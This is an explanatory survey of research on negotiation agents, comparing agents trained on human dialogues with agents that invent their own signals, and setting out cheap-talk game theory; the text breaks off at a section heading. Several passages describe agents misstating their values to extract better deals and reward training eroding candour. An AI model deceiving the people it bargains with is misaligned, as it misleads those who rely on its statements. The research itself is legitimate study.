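# Learning the Language of Negotiation from Human Dialogues or from Agents' Own Interaction

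## The negotiation game and two ways of learning to talk in it

Negotiation is a dialogue in which parties who see their interests as divergent look for an agreement. People negotiate over prices, salaries, household chores and treaties, and researchers have long wanted machines that can negotiate too, either on a person's behalf or as practice partners for students. A machine that negotiates in words has to bargain, which means working out what to ask for and what to give up. It also has to talk, which means sending messages that the other side can act on and understanding the replies.

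Researchers have tried two ways of teaching artificial agents to negotiate. One is to train a model to imitate many human negotiations, and perhaps improve it afterwards with rewards for good deals. The other is to have two untrained agents bargain by exchanging symbols that start out meaningless, reward them for the deals they reach, and see whether the symbols come to carry any information. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) took the first approach in *Deal or No Deal?*, training neural networks on several thousand recorded human negotiations. Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) took the second in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, where agents learned only from each other. Both groups used nearly the same game.

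### Dividing a pool of items

Two players see the same small pool of items and have to split it between them. Each has a private list of what one unit of each item is worth to them. They take turns sending messages. If they reach a deal, each player's score is the total value of the items they received, according to their own list. If they don't, both score zero.

In Lewis and colleagues' version, the pool holds five to seven items of three types (books, hats and balls). The values are whole numbers, and the whole pool is worth exactly 10 points to each player. Every item is worth something to at least one player, and some items are worth something to both, so the players cannot both score 10. When one player signals that they have reached a deal, each player separately enters the division they understood. If the entries conflict, even through a misunderstanding, both players score zero.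 After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score zero.

Cao and colleagues replaced the books, hats and balls with peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. A unit can be worth anything from 0 to 10 points, and an agent's values need not add up to a fixed total. At every turn an agent makes a formal proposal, giving the number of each item it would keep, and it can also send a string of symbols. Either agent can end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. The experimenters could hide the proposals, the symbols or both from the receiving agent. When the proposals are hidden, an agent that accepts a deal has not seen the split and can learn about it only from the symbols.

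They also made the length of each game random, between 4 and 10 turns. With a known limit of ten, the agent that moves first can wait until turn nine and demand almost everything, because the other agent gets nothing if it refuses at turn ten.

Both papers use a task that social scientists call multi-issue bargaining, which *Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans* (Gratch, DeVault and colleagues) describes as a de facto standard for teaching and research on negotiation. Both trace their version to *Toward Natural Turn-Taking in a Virtual Human Negotiation Agent* (DeVault, Mell and Gratch, 2015). In that study, people bargained over a storage locker of records, lamps and a painting, either face to face or with an animated character controlled by hidden operators. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes the version with books,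 hats and balls among seven games for testing language models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

### One game worked through

Lewis and colleagues describe a game between a person and one of their trained agents. The pool held one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 3 points to the human, the hat 1 and each ball 2. To the agent, the book was worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing.

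The book and the hat can each go to either side, and the three balls can be split four ways, so there are 16 possible divisions. Twelve of them are wasteful because they give the agent at least one ball, and moving a ball to the human would add 2 points to the human's score without lowering the agent's. The other four, which give the human all three balls, are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side can gain without the other losing.

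| Human receives | Agent receives | Human's score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 balls | book, hat | 6 | 10 |
| 3 balls, hat | book | 7 | 6 |
| 3 balls, book | hat | 9 | 4 |
| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 |

The two scores add up to 16 in the first row and 10 in the last, so the players are not dividing a fixed total. If both had the human's list, every division would total 10, and each point one side gained would be a point the other lost. Gratch and colleagues note that inexperienced negotiators often assume they are in that situation when they are not.

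Talk helps because neither player knows what the items are worth to the other. With one book, one hat and three balls, there are 26 ways to assign whole-number values so that the items total 10 points, and the human can't rule out any of them for the agent. The balls might be worth 3 points each to the agent, or nothing. If only the balls are worthless to the agent, and it has learned that an item worthless to one player must be worth something to the other, it can narrow the human's possible sets of values to 15. If the agent truthfully said that the balls were worth nothing to it, the human's 26 possibilities would fall to 11.

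But the agent has little reason to send that sentence. A human who knows the agent will give up the balls for nothing can press for the book as well, which leads to the 9–4 division. An agent that claims to need the balls can "give them up" in exchange for the book and the hat and reach 6–10 without conceding anything it values. Gratch and colleagues call this "invented" value, and it is possible whenever one side is indifferent to something the other side wants.

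The human faces a similar temptation. If the human admits that the balls make up 6 of the 10 points, the agent learns that offering only the balls is enough to get an agreement, since 6 is better than zero. If the human instead insists that no deal is worth having without the book, an agent that believes this may settle for the hat, since 4 is also better than zero. Each side can gain by misstating its values if the other side believes it, so a listener who knows this has reason to discount what it hears. DeVault and colleagues observe that negotiators often withhold or misrepresent their interests for this reason, and so miss deals that would have been better for both. Game theorists use the term cheap talk for such messages, which have no direct effect on the payoffs, are not binding, and cannot be checked.

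In the actual conversation, the agent opened by offering the balls in return for the hat and the book, which is the 6–10 division. The human refused, asked for the book and offered everything else. That counter-offer would have given the human 3 points and the agent 4, worse for both than the offer the human had just turned down. The agent repeated its demand, the human checked that all the balls were included, and they agreed on the 6–10 division.

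### Learning from examples, from reward and in self-play

Supervised learning trains a model on inputs paired with known correct outputs. For a negotiator, the input is the item pool, the player's own values and the conversation so far, and the output is the next word that a person actually wrote. Training adjusts the model to make that word more probable. Lewis and colleagues turned each recorded dialogue into two such examples, one from each player's point of view. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* that this method aims only at average human behaviour. Training does not favour sentences that led to good deals over sentences that led to bad ones.

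Reinforcement learning trains an agent with a score instead of right answers. Both groups used a rule called REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After a game, the rule compares the agent's score with a running average of recent scores. If the score was above average, the rule raises the probability of the choices the agent made in that game, and if it was below, the rule lowers it. Because the score comes only at the end, a harmless remark in a game that went badly also becomes less likely.

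*Language Evolution with Deep Learning* (Rita, Michel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the contrast with chess. With supervised learning, a model would copy a professional's moves from a dataset. With reinforcement learning, it would play whole games and be rewarded for winning, which is slower and more complex but needs no data. A model can also learn by imitation first and then by reward, a sequence that developers of large dialogue systems later used.

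Reinforcement learning requires far more games than people will play, so in self-play the agent plays with an artificial partner, either a copy of itself or another trained agent. Cao and colleagues updated both players throughout their experiments. Lewis and colleagues updated only one, because they found that updating both moved the wording away from human language. The other player was a fixed model trained to imitate people.

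The choice of partner also affects what self-play can discover. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a game of pure conflict, rewarding each player for exploiting the other keeps producing new situations to learn from. In a cooperative game with several workable arrangements, the players can settle on the first one they find, and then neither has any reason to try another alone. Dividing a pool of items involves both cooperation and conflict, because the players both want to avoid waste but disagree about who should benefit.

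### Top-down and bottom-up

The names for the two routes come from Cao and colleagues' closing discussion. They described Lewis and colleagues as taking "a top-down approach to learning to negotiate by leveraging dialogue data" and presented their own work as a "bottom up" alternative, in which agents learn to communicate directly from interaction with their peers.

The two routes differ in where the words come from. On the top-down route, an agent starts with a human vocabulary whose meanings were settled before the game began, while on the bottom-up route it starts with meaningless symbols, and any meaning develops because it helps the agents score. The labels can mislead because reward does not separate the routes. Lewis and colleagues also trained with reward after the imitation stage.

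In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) made a case for agents learning to communicate from scratch. They argued that training on "canned" conversations teaches statistical associations between words but misses that people use words to coordinate with others and make things happen. Their agents learned by playing a game in which one has to tell the other which of two images is the target. They wanted the agents to develop a language "portable to new situations and to new communication partners", especially humans.

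The opposing argument is that a code invented for a game is not a human language. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separate learning "how" to say something, which a model can do from ordinary text, from learning "what" to say, which it can do from reward. They conclude that neither is adequate without the other.

Cao and colleagues hoped for a similar division of labour. Agents would interact with each other to learn the reasoning that a domain requires, with "a general-purpose language layer at the top producing natural language". In the game above, the lower part of such a system would decide to trade the balls for the book and the hat, and the upper part would put the offer into English. The proposal assumes that choosing an offer can be separated from wording it, and that the upper part can express whatever the lower part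 has learned. Cao and colleagues suggested this as future work in 2018 and did not build it.

### Three senses of grounding

Researchers call a word "grounded" when it is tied to something, but they disagree about what that something is. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) count five notions of grounding used across philosophy, cognitive science and AI, and say that people often conflate them. Three senses matter for negotiating agents.

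A message is grounded in the game if it has a fixed link to the items, actions or payoffs. The formal proposals of Cao and colleagues are grounded by design. The first number always refers to the same item, and if the other agent accepts, the sender keeps exactly the amounts in its proposal. Their symbol strings have no such link at first, though training may create one.

A message is grounded in human language if it means to the agent roughly what it would mean to a human speaker. Messages can be grounded in the game without being grounded in human language, and vice versa. If two agents always use the symbol 7 for "I keep the balls", the symbol is firmly linked to the game, but no person could read it. Another agent might write perfect English, but make claims about needing the hat that are unrelated to the hat's value or to the deals it accepts. A person would understand every sentence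 and learn nothing about the game from them.

Conversational grounding is the process by which speakers together try to establish that what one of them has said has been understood. Coelho Mollo and Millière take the idea from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who described it in 1991. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) lists acknowledgements, relevant next turns and continued attention as the evidence people ordinarily look for. The game above contains a clear case. The agent had said it would take the book and the hat but hadn't mentioned the balls. The human asked, "I get all the balls?", and the agent confirmed it. Conflicting entries would have given both players zero, so this exchange protected all 16 points.

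Explicit repairs of this kind are uncommon in ordinary talk. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count by Matthew Purver in which 418 of about 11,800 turns in a corpus of British conversation, around 3.5 per cent, were requests for clarification. The primer also explains how one sense can support another. If someone points at a flower and says that it is a dahlia, the listener learns a new word together with the thing it names. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the related point that two speakers may use the same word but connect it to the world differently, so they have to work out a shared use.

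### New scenarios, new partners, new games

An agent that bargains well in its training games may have learned something general or only memorised what worked. Rita and colleagues compare the usual test for this to an exam made of exercises the students have not seen. For a negotiator, the scenario, the partner or the game itself can be new.

New scenarios are the mildest test because they change only the quantities and values of the items and keep the same rules and item types. Lewis and colleagues set aside 252 of their 2,236 scenarios for testing, and Cao and colleagues set aside 640 games.

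Working with a new partner is harder, because agents can come to depend on what *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes as arbitrary conventions that work only among agents trained together. In an example from Jha and colleagues, two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward by moving to different goal squares. One pair may settle on red going up and blue going down, while another pair settles on the reverse. Each arrangement works perfectly within its own pair, but a red agent from one pair and a blue agent from the other will head for the same square. Researchers test for this problem with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs.

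A stranger may not understand any message from agents that invented their own code, because the code is a convention they share only with their training partners. Agents trained on English share a language with strangers, but their bargaining habits may still suit only the partner they practised against.

A new game changes the structure of the task: what the parties are bargaining over, how the payoffs work, or whether the encounter is a negotiation at all. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) illustrates the difference between a new game and a new scenario, using conversations from Sotopia, a collection of simulated social situations. It splits the negotiation scenarios 80 to 20 between training and testing, and holds out every scenario labelled as competitive for a separate, harder test. Lewis and colleagues had trained on only one game, and they ended their paper with a plan to try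 other negotiation tasks and see whether a model could transfer its strategies between them.

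## What game theory predicts about messages that cost nothing

Game theorists have worked out how much information can pass between bargainers with reasons to mislead each other. Their results depend on what the players know and want, so they apply to people, to agents trained on human dialogue and to agents that start with meaningless symbols. The central idea is equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

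### Signals that start out meaningless

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis set out to explain how people could share conventions, including a language, without having agreed on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Bertrand Russell's version of the puzzle: nobody can suppose that "a parliament of hitherto speechless elders" met and agreed to call a cow a cow.

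Lewis's answer uses a signalling game. Suppose a pool holds one book and one hat. Only one of them is useful to the sender, with equal chances of either, and the sender knows which. The receiver wants neither and has to hand one over. Both score 1 if the sender gets the useful item and 0 otherwise. Before the receiver chooses, the sender can show one of two symbols, 3 or 7.

The sender has four possible rules: show 3 for the book and 7 for the hat, do the reverse, always show 3, or always show 7. The receiver also has four, two that respond to the symbol and two that ignore it. Of the 16 combinations, two succeed every time, two fail every time, and twelve succeed half the time. The two successful combinations differ in whether 3 means "book" or "hat". Once the players are using either one, neither gains by changing rules alone.

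Lewis treated whole languages in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions*, he saw a convention as a practice that solves a coordination problem in a community in a way that benefits everyone but is arbitrary. Because the choice of code is arbitrary, a sender may use one code while the receiver uses the other. These are the two combinations that always fail, and such a pair would do better by guessing.

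The game Lazaridou and colleagues used in 2016, picking out a target image, descends from Lewis's game. In *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) note that the agents in the representative experiments they survey share a single reward, as Lewis's players do. Much of the early evidence for the bottom-up route therefore comes from games in which no agent has a reason to lie.

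### Why ignoring messages is always stable

Agents with shared interests can still fail to communicate. Suppose the sender always shows 3 and the receiver always hands over the book. Switching to 7 would not help the sender, because the receiver would hand over the book anyway. The receiver cannot learn anything from the symbol, because it is the same whichever item the sender needs. They succeed half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

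Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why every game with free messages has a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages are unrelated to what they know and the listener ignores them. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, because the speaker cannot influence a listener who ignores the messages and the listener cannot learn from noise. The only assumption about payoffs is that messages do not directly change them, so the result holds for close allies as well as rivals, and for any size of vocabulary.

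### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the case where the two parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability. The firm sets her pay and workload according to how able it thinks she is. Sally likes money, so she wants the firm to overestimate her ability somewhat, but not so much that she ends up in a job she cannot do.

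In the simplest version, Sally's ability *t* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The firm hears her message and picks a job level *a*. The firm loses (*a* − *t*)², so it wants the level to match her ability. Sally loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)², so she wants a level higher than her ability by *b*, the bias. Both sides know *b*.

With a bias of 0.05, an applicant with ability 0.40 would claim 0.45 if the firm believed exact statements. If the firm subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, she would claim 0.50, and so on. Full honesty is therefore not an equilibrium at any bias above zero.

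Vague statements can be credible even when exact ones are not. Suppose the firm recognises only a few messages, such as "low", "middle" and "high", and interprets each as a range of abilities. Its best response to a message is the midpoint of that range. Sally can no longer exaggerate slightly, because she must either report her own range or jump to another one.

For this to be stable, an applicant exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Let the range below the cut-off have length *p* and the range above it length *q*. The lower message gets her a level *p*/2 below her ability, and the higher one gets her a level *q*/2 above it. She wants a level *b* above her ability, so the lower message misses her target by *p*/2 + *b* and the higher one by *q*/2 − *b*. Setting these equal gives *q* = *p* + 4*b*, so each range is longer than the one below it by four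 times the bias.

Suppose there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *x*. Together they must fill the interval from 0 to 1, so *Nx* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. Since *x* must be positive, 2*bN*(*N* − 1) must be less than 1. At a bias of 0.05 this expression is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so there can be at most three. With three ranges, the cut-offs are about 0.133 and 0.467, and the firm responds to the three messages with levels of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. The applicant with ability 0.40 would like 0.45, which is closer to 0.30 than to 0.73, so she truthfully says "middle".

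| Bias | Most ranges possible | Cut-offs | Firm's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | none needed | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.29 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square distance between the level the firm picks and the applicant's true ability. It grows steadily with the bias, so conflict makes messages coarser well before it makes them useless. At a bias of 0.20, the firm can still separate the bottom tenth of applicants from everyone else. From 0.25 upward, messages can't divide applicants into even two ranges, and only babbling is possible.

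Equilibria with fewer ranges also exist at each bias, but Crawford and Sobel proved that both sides prefer the one with the most ranges before the speaker learns her private information. In this version, Sally's expected loss is always the firm's plus *b*², so before learning her ability she would commit to complete honesty, but cheap talk gives her no way to do it.

### Free talk in bargaining

In Crawford and Sobel's model, one party talks and the other acts. In bargaining, both parties have private information and make decisions, and some economists doubted that cheap talk could affect the outcome. *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) argued that it could. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) shows that the effect of cheap talk depends heavily on what is for sale. In that paper's model, a buyer and a seller exchange messages for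 a fixed number of rounds, and then the seller posts binding prices.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that when a single good is for sale, any equilibrium with messages gives both parties the same payoffs as some equilibrium in which the messages are uninformative. In one of their examples, the buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5, 30 and 65 per cent, and the seller's cost is either $40 or nothing. Without talk, the seller charges $50 whatever her cost. The buyer could propose to send message A if the value is $100 or $10, and message B if it is $50. After A, the seller would charge $100 if her cost is $40 and $10 if it is nothing. If the buyer kept to this code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by sending B and expects to gain $24 by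 sending A. Every buyer therefore sends A, and the seller learns nothing.

Talk can help when buyers differ in which item they prefer. In another example, a car dealer has one car, red or blue, which cost her $30, and the buyer does not yet know its colour. Half of buyers are sticklers, who would pay $40 for their preferred colour and nothing for the other. The other half are enthusiasts, who would pay $48 for their preferred colour and $46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer charges $46 and sells only to enthusiasts. If the buyer first names a preferred colour and the car matches, the dealer earns more by charging $40 and selling to both types. Her expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected gain rises from $0.50 to $2. An enthusiast who prefers red expects to gain $4 whether they tell the truth or lie, so they have no reason to lie.

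Saying "I can't pay much" lowers the price for any buyer, so every buyer would say it. Saying "I'd rather have the red one" lowers the price of one car but not of another, so different buyers have reasons to say different things. Negotiators dividing a pool of books, hats and balls can make both kinds of statement. They might credibly reveal which items they prefer even if nobody believes them about how badly they need a deal. The theorem does not settle this, though, because that game has no money or posted prices.

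Informative talk can also hurt the person who talks. In an example with two goods, the seller asks the buyer, before posting her prices, which one they value more. Her expected profit rises from $335 to $339, and the buyer's expected gain falls from $15 to $11. Staying silent does not protect the buyer, because the seller can announce that she will treat silence as a particular answer.

Such signals seem to appear in real bargaining. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. They argue that sellers use round numbers to show that they will accept less for a quick sale. Patient sellers don't want to copy the signal because it brings lower offers. The literal meaning of "$300"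 has nothing to do with impatience, so the signal is a convention like those in Lewis's game, although these buyers and sellers already share a language.

### What a sentence says and whether to believe it

Farrell and Rabin point out that Sally could announce high ability with the word "swordfish" and low ability with "sauerkraut" if the firm understood the code. People who share a language instead start from a sentence's usual meaning, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it exactly when it is true.

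They assume that speakers of a rich common language can always make themselves understood, so a message can fail only if the receiver doesn't believe it. Under this assumption, babbling looks absurd in the game with the book and the hat, because the receiver would have to hear "the book, please" from someone with no reason to lie and treat it as noise.

Joseph Farrell turned this idea into a formal test in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). The test considers a new message, a "neologism", that nobody uses in a given equilibrium but everyone would understand, of the form "I am one of these types". The neologism is credible if all the types it names would gain from being believed and no other type would. An equilibrium fails the test if some credible neologism would upset it. In some games every equilibrium fails, which seriously limits the test. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning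 and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, note that the uniform-quadratic case above is one of these games.

Lai and Lim tested the idea on people. In their games a sender learned which of two types they were, and a receiver chose among three actions: one suited to each type and a safe one for a receiver who did not know the type. An honest sender earned 20 points. In the first game both types would have earned 30 from the safe action, so "I won't tell you" was credible and gave honest senders a reason to stop revealing their type. In the second game the safe action was worth 50 to one type and only 10 to the other, so refusing to answer would have revealed the sender's type. Subjects played the honest equilibrium more often in the second game, where Farrell's test favoured it.

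The researchers then replaced the sentences with two meaningless symbols and later added a third. Most groups developed distinct meanings for the first two, although their behaviour varied more than it had with sentences. The third symbol disrupted the code in a smaller share of groups when the honest equilibrium passed Farrell's test. Incentives therefore affected behaviour in the same direction with and without a shared language.

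A shared language helps less if the players are unsure that they share it. *Fragile meaning* (2024) reports an experiment in which both players agreed on the best action in every situation, but it was uncertain whether messages with an obvious meaning were available. Receivers tended to ignore the messages, even though using them in the obvious way would have given both players their highest payoffs.

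The two routes to negotiation differ in the same way as Lai and Lim's two sets of games. Training on human dialogue gives sentences their meaning, so a listener understands an agent's "I need the hat" as a claim about the hat. Whether the listener should believe it depends on incentives, which more dialogue does not change. For agents that start with meaningless symbols, both meaning and credibility depend on the payoffs. If a listener has good reason to ignore a symbol, the sender has no reason to use it consistently, so it never acquires a meaning. When interests conflict sharply, theory therefore suggests that top-down agents will make understandable but unreliable claims and bottom-up agents will produce noise.

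A model may also learn some honesty from human dialogues. Lai and Lim call it a robust finding that people in cheap-talk experiments communicate more than equilibrium predicts. Farrell and Rabin cite a 1995 bargaining experiment in which people who could talk realised more of the gains from trade than theory allows for self-interested players. A model that imitates such people could pick up their candour, but further training that rewards only the model's own score would do nothing to preserve it.

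### Does language need cooperation?

Cao and colleagues found that prosocial agents, which were rewarded for the sum of both scores, learned to use the symbol strings, while self-interested agents did not. They took this as evidence "that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge". As support, they cited Crawford and Sobel for the claim that we should expect no communication once interests "diverge by a finite amount".

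Messages convey no information in equilibrium if the sender's and receiver's interests diverge enough. In the uniform-quadratic case, the threshold is 0.25, and any smaller divergence leaves room for coarse but informative messages. Crawford and Sobel's theorem supports the claim that closer interests allow more precise communication. Negotiators who both lose when a deal fails have some interests in common, so the theorem does not rule out useful talk between them.

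A better explanation for the failure is that the game made agents accept or refuse splits they could not see, with only symbols to go on. A self-interested proposer therefore risks nothing by demanding every item it values, whatever it seemed to promise through its symbols.

Farrell and Rabin would call such a promise not self-committing, because the speaker has no incentive to keep it even if the listener believes it. Their example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by making little effort whatever the other does, so a promise of high effort is not credible. Prosocial agents have no incentive to break the promise, because both want the same division. The experiment therefore shows what happens when cheap talk has to replace a visible, binding offer, which is harder than adding information to one.

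Cao and colleagues offered their own partial explanation. Their agents had no memory of earlier games, and the researchers suspected that repeated play would make lying riskier because a partner could punish it later. This fits Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's finding that repeated play is one of the changes that make talk valuable even with a single good.

### Whether learning finds an informative equilibrium

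The theorems describe states that would be stable if agents reached them, but they do not show that a learning algorithm will reach them. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), an informative protocol that is not an equilibrium "will not survive training, whatever the architecture". Training may also fail to produce an informative protocol that is an equilibrium. When two untrained agents exchange random symbols, the receiver has no pattern to respond to. As long as the receiver does not respond, all symbols earn the sender the same reward on average, so reward gives it no reason to prefer one.

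Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, studied how a learner might escape from this state. They replaced Crawford and Sobel's sender with a simple reinforcement learner. It keeps a running estimate of each message's payoff in each situation, usually sends the messages with the highest estimates, and sometimes tries one at random. The receiver does not have to learn, because it always knows the sender's current strategy and plays the best response to it.

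With no bias, the sender and receiver learned to move away from babbling even when the sender's first messages were completely uninformative. In the baseline version, every stable outcome captured at least 98 per cent of the benefit of full honesty. The rest was lost because the sender sometimes tried messages at random. Since any message might be one of these trials, the receiver responded cautiously, and the sender learned to exaggerate to compensate.

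When the sender was biased, its strategy never settled, and even Crawford and Sobel's equilibria were unstable. In simulations, it sent the same message for all states above a threshold. Below the threshold, its messages revealed the state almost exactly, but their meanings kept changing because in each state the sender gained by using the message for the state just above. Both players did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

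This qualifies the claim about what survives training, since no fixed protocol lasted but the messages stayed informative because the receiver adapted to every change in the code. A receiver that learned slowly might fall behind and start ignoring the messages. Calvano and colleagues point to simulations by Condorelli and Furlan (2023) in which both sides learn and still transmit a good deal of information. They also cite a proof by Pawlowitsch (2008) that a simple evolutionary process can get stuck on a poor code even when both sides want the same thing. Experiments are needed to show how well two neural networks communicate when they learn together over several turns of bargaining.

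## Experiments that trained agents on recorded human negotiations

Words in human dialogues already have meanings, so an agent trained on them has to learn those meanings and some skill at bargaining, but does not have to develop a language from meaningless messages. In 2017, Lewis and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn both from unlabelled dialogues. Much of the later work on the top-down approach reuses their data, their training procedure or both.

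### Collecting and encoding the dialogues

Lewis and colleagues paired US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play the game by typing messages to each other. Each worker earned $0.15 per dialogue, plus $0.05 for a maximal score. The pairs produced 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios, averaging 6.6 turns per dialogue and 7.6 words per turn. Both players entered the same division in 80.1 per cent of the dialogues, and 76.9 per cent of those deals were Pareto-optimal. The average score was 6.0 points.

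Each dialogue yields two training examples, one for each player. An example begins with six numbers, which give the count of each item type and its value to that player. In the game with one book, one hat and three balls, the human's example would begin 1 3 1 1 3 2 and the agent's 1 6 1 4 3 0. The conversation comes next, with markers that show whether that player wrote or read each message. The example ends with six numbers showing how many of each item each player received.

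### A network that predicts both speakers

The network was recurrent, meaning it read text one word at a time and kept a running summary as a list of numbers. At each step it used this summary, the latest word and the player's six starting numbers to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. When the conversation ended, another part of the network read the whole dialogue and predicted the deal, choosing only from divisions that gave each item to exactly one side.

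Training minimised a single loss with two parts:

loss = −Σ log *p*(next word | earlier words, own items and values) − 0.5 × Σ log *p*(entry in the deal | whole dialogue, own items and values)

The first part of the training loss penalises the network for giving a low probability to a word that a person wrote. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.7 if the network gave the word a probability of 0.5, and about 3.0 if it gave 0.05. The second part applies the same penalty to the six numbers in the deal, at half the weight. This trains the network to connect words with their effect on the deal, because it can predict who got the hat only if it has learned which phrases give a hat away.

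The network learned to predict both players' words, so it could simulate a whole conversation by itself. Because it was given only its own player's values, the simulated partner had no list of values and behaved as people in the data typically did.

After this training the network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. When two copies played each other, they reached a deal in 87.9 per cent of games, more often than people did, but only 49.6 per cent of those deals were Pareto-optimal. Lewis and colleagues point to a bias caused by choosing likely sentences. There are fewer ways to agree than to make another offer, so an acceptance tends to be more probable than any particular counter-offer, even when a counter-offer would earn more.

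### Reward training against a frozen partner

To make the network bargain harder, Lewis and colleagues had it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself. After each game, they used the REINFORCE rule to update the network based on its reward. Later words in the conversation had more weight in the update. Each word counted 5 per cent less than the one after it, so a word 20 places before the end counted for about 36 per cent as much as the last one.

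After every four reward updates, the researchers made one supervised update on the human dialogues to limit language drift, in which a model's wording moves away from human usage. The learner played 4,086 simulated games in total.

### Planning by simulated conversation

The other improvement changed how the agent chose a message and needed no further training. Lewis and colleagues called the method dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the agent went through the following steps:

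1. It wrote 10 candidate messages by sampling from its own predictions.
2. For each candidate, it played out the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides.
3. For each of these simulated conversations, it predicted the final deal and worked out its own score. It multiplied the score by the probability it gave to that deal, because both sides get nothing if their entries conflict.
4. It averaged the five results for each candidate and sent the message with the highest average.

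In the game with the book, the hat and the balls, the human offered everything except the book, a deal worth 4 points to the agent. The agent could accept or repeat its demand for the book and the hat, which was worth 10. If accepting guaranteed the 4 points and the human would otherwise either give in or leave without a deal, repeating the demand would be the better choice when the human gave in more than 40 per cent of the time. If the simulated human gave in three times out of five, the demand would average 6 points, so the agent would repeat it. The method therefore depends on how accurately the agent estimates how often people give in.

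### Results against the model and against people

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on the 252 scenarios they had set aside, playing them against the imitation model and against Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that their partners were human. In the table, each pair of scores lists the agent's average first and its partner's second. Games without a deal count as zero except in the last column.

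| Agent | Score against the imitation model | Score against people | Games with people that ended in a deal | Score against people when they made a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 to 7.6 |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 to 7.5 |
| Planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 to 7.4 |
| Reward training and planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 to 7.1 |

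Against the imitation model, reward training and planning each raised the agent's score, and an agent that used both scored almost twice as much as its partner. Against people, reward training alone lowered the average score from 4.7 to 4.3 because the agent made fewer deals, though it scored slightly more per deal.

The full system was the only agent that outscored its human partners, by 4.6 points to 4.2. It came out ahead because its partners earned less than the imitation model's partners, who averaged 5.8. Its own score was no better than the imitation model's 4.7. The full system and its partner together earned 8.8 points, compared with 10.5 for the imitation model and its partner and 12.0 for two people. The losses came from the 43 per cent of games that ended without a deal, since 82.4 per cent of the deals it did reach were Pareto-optimal. The agent that used planning alone earned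 the most for itself, 5.2 points.

The 2017 paper's table gives no margins of error, and some of these gaps are small. In a later study with about 100 human conversations per agent, the standard error of an agent's average score was between 0.3 and 0.4 points. If the 2017 tests were of similar size, a drop of 0.4 could be due to chance. The fall in agreement from 76.5 to 57.2 per cent is less likely to be due to chance.

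Lewis and colleagues report that people often preferred to leave with nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. The goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. Workers may also have had little financial reason to accept a poor deal. During the data collection, the bonus went only to maximal scores, so accepting 3 points earned no more money than walking away. Lewis and colleagues do not report the pay for the tests against the agents.

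### Why a simulated partner misleads training

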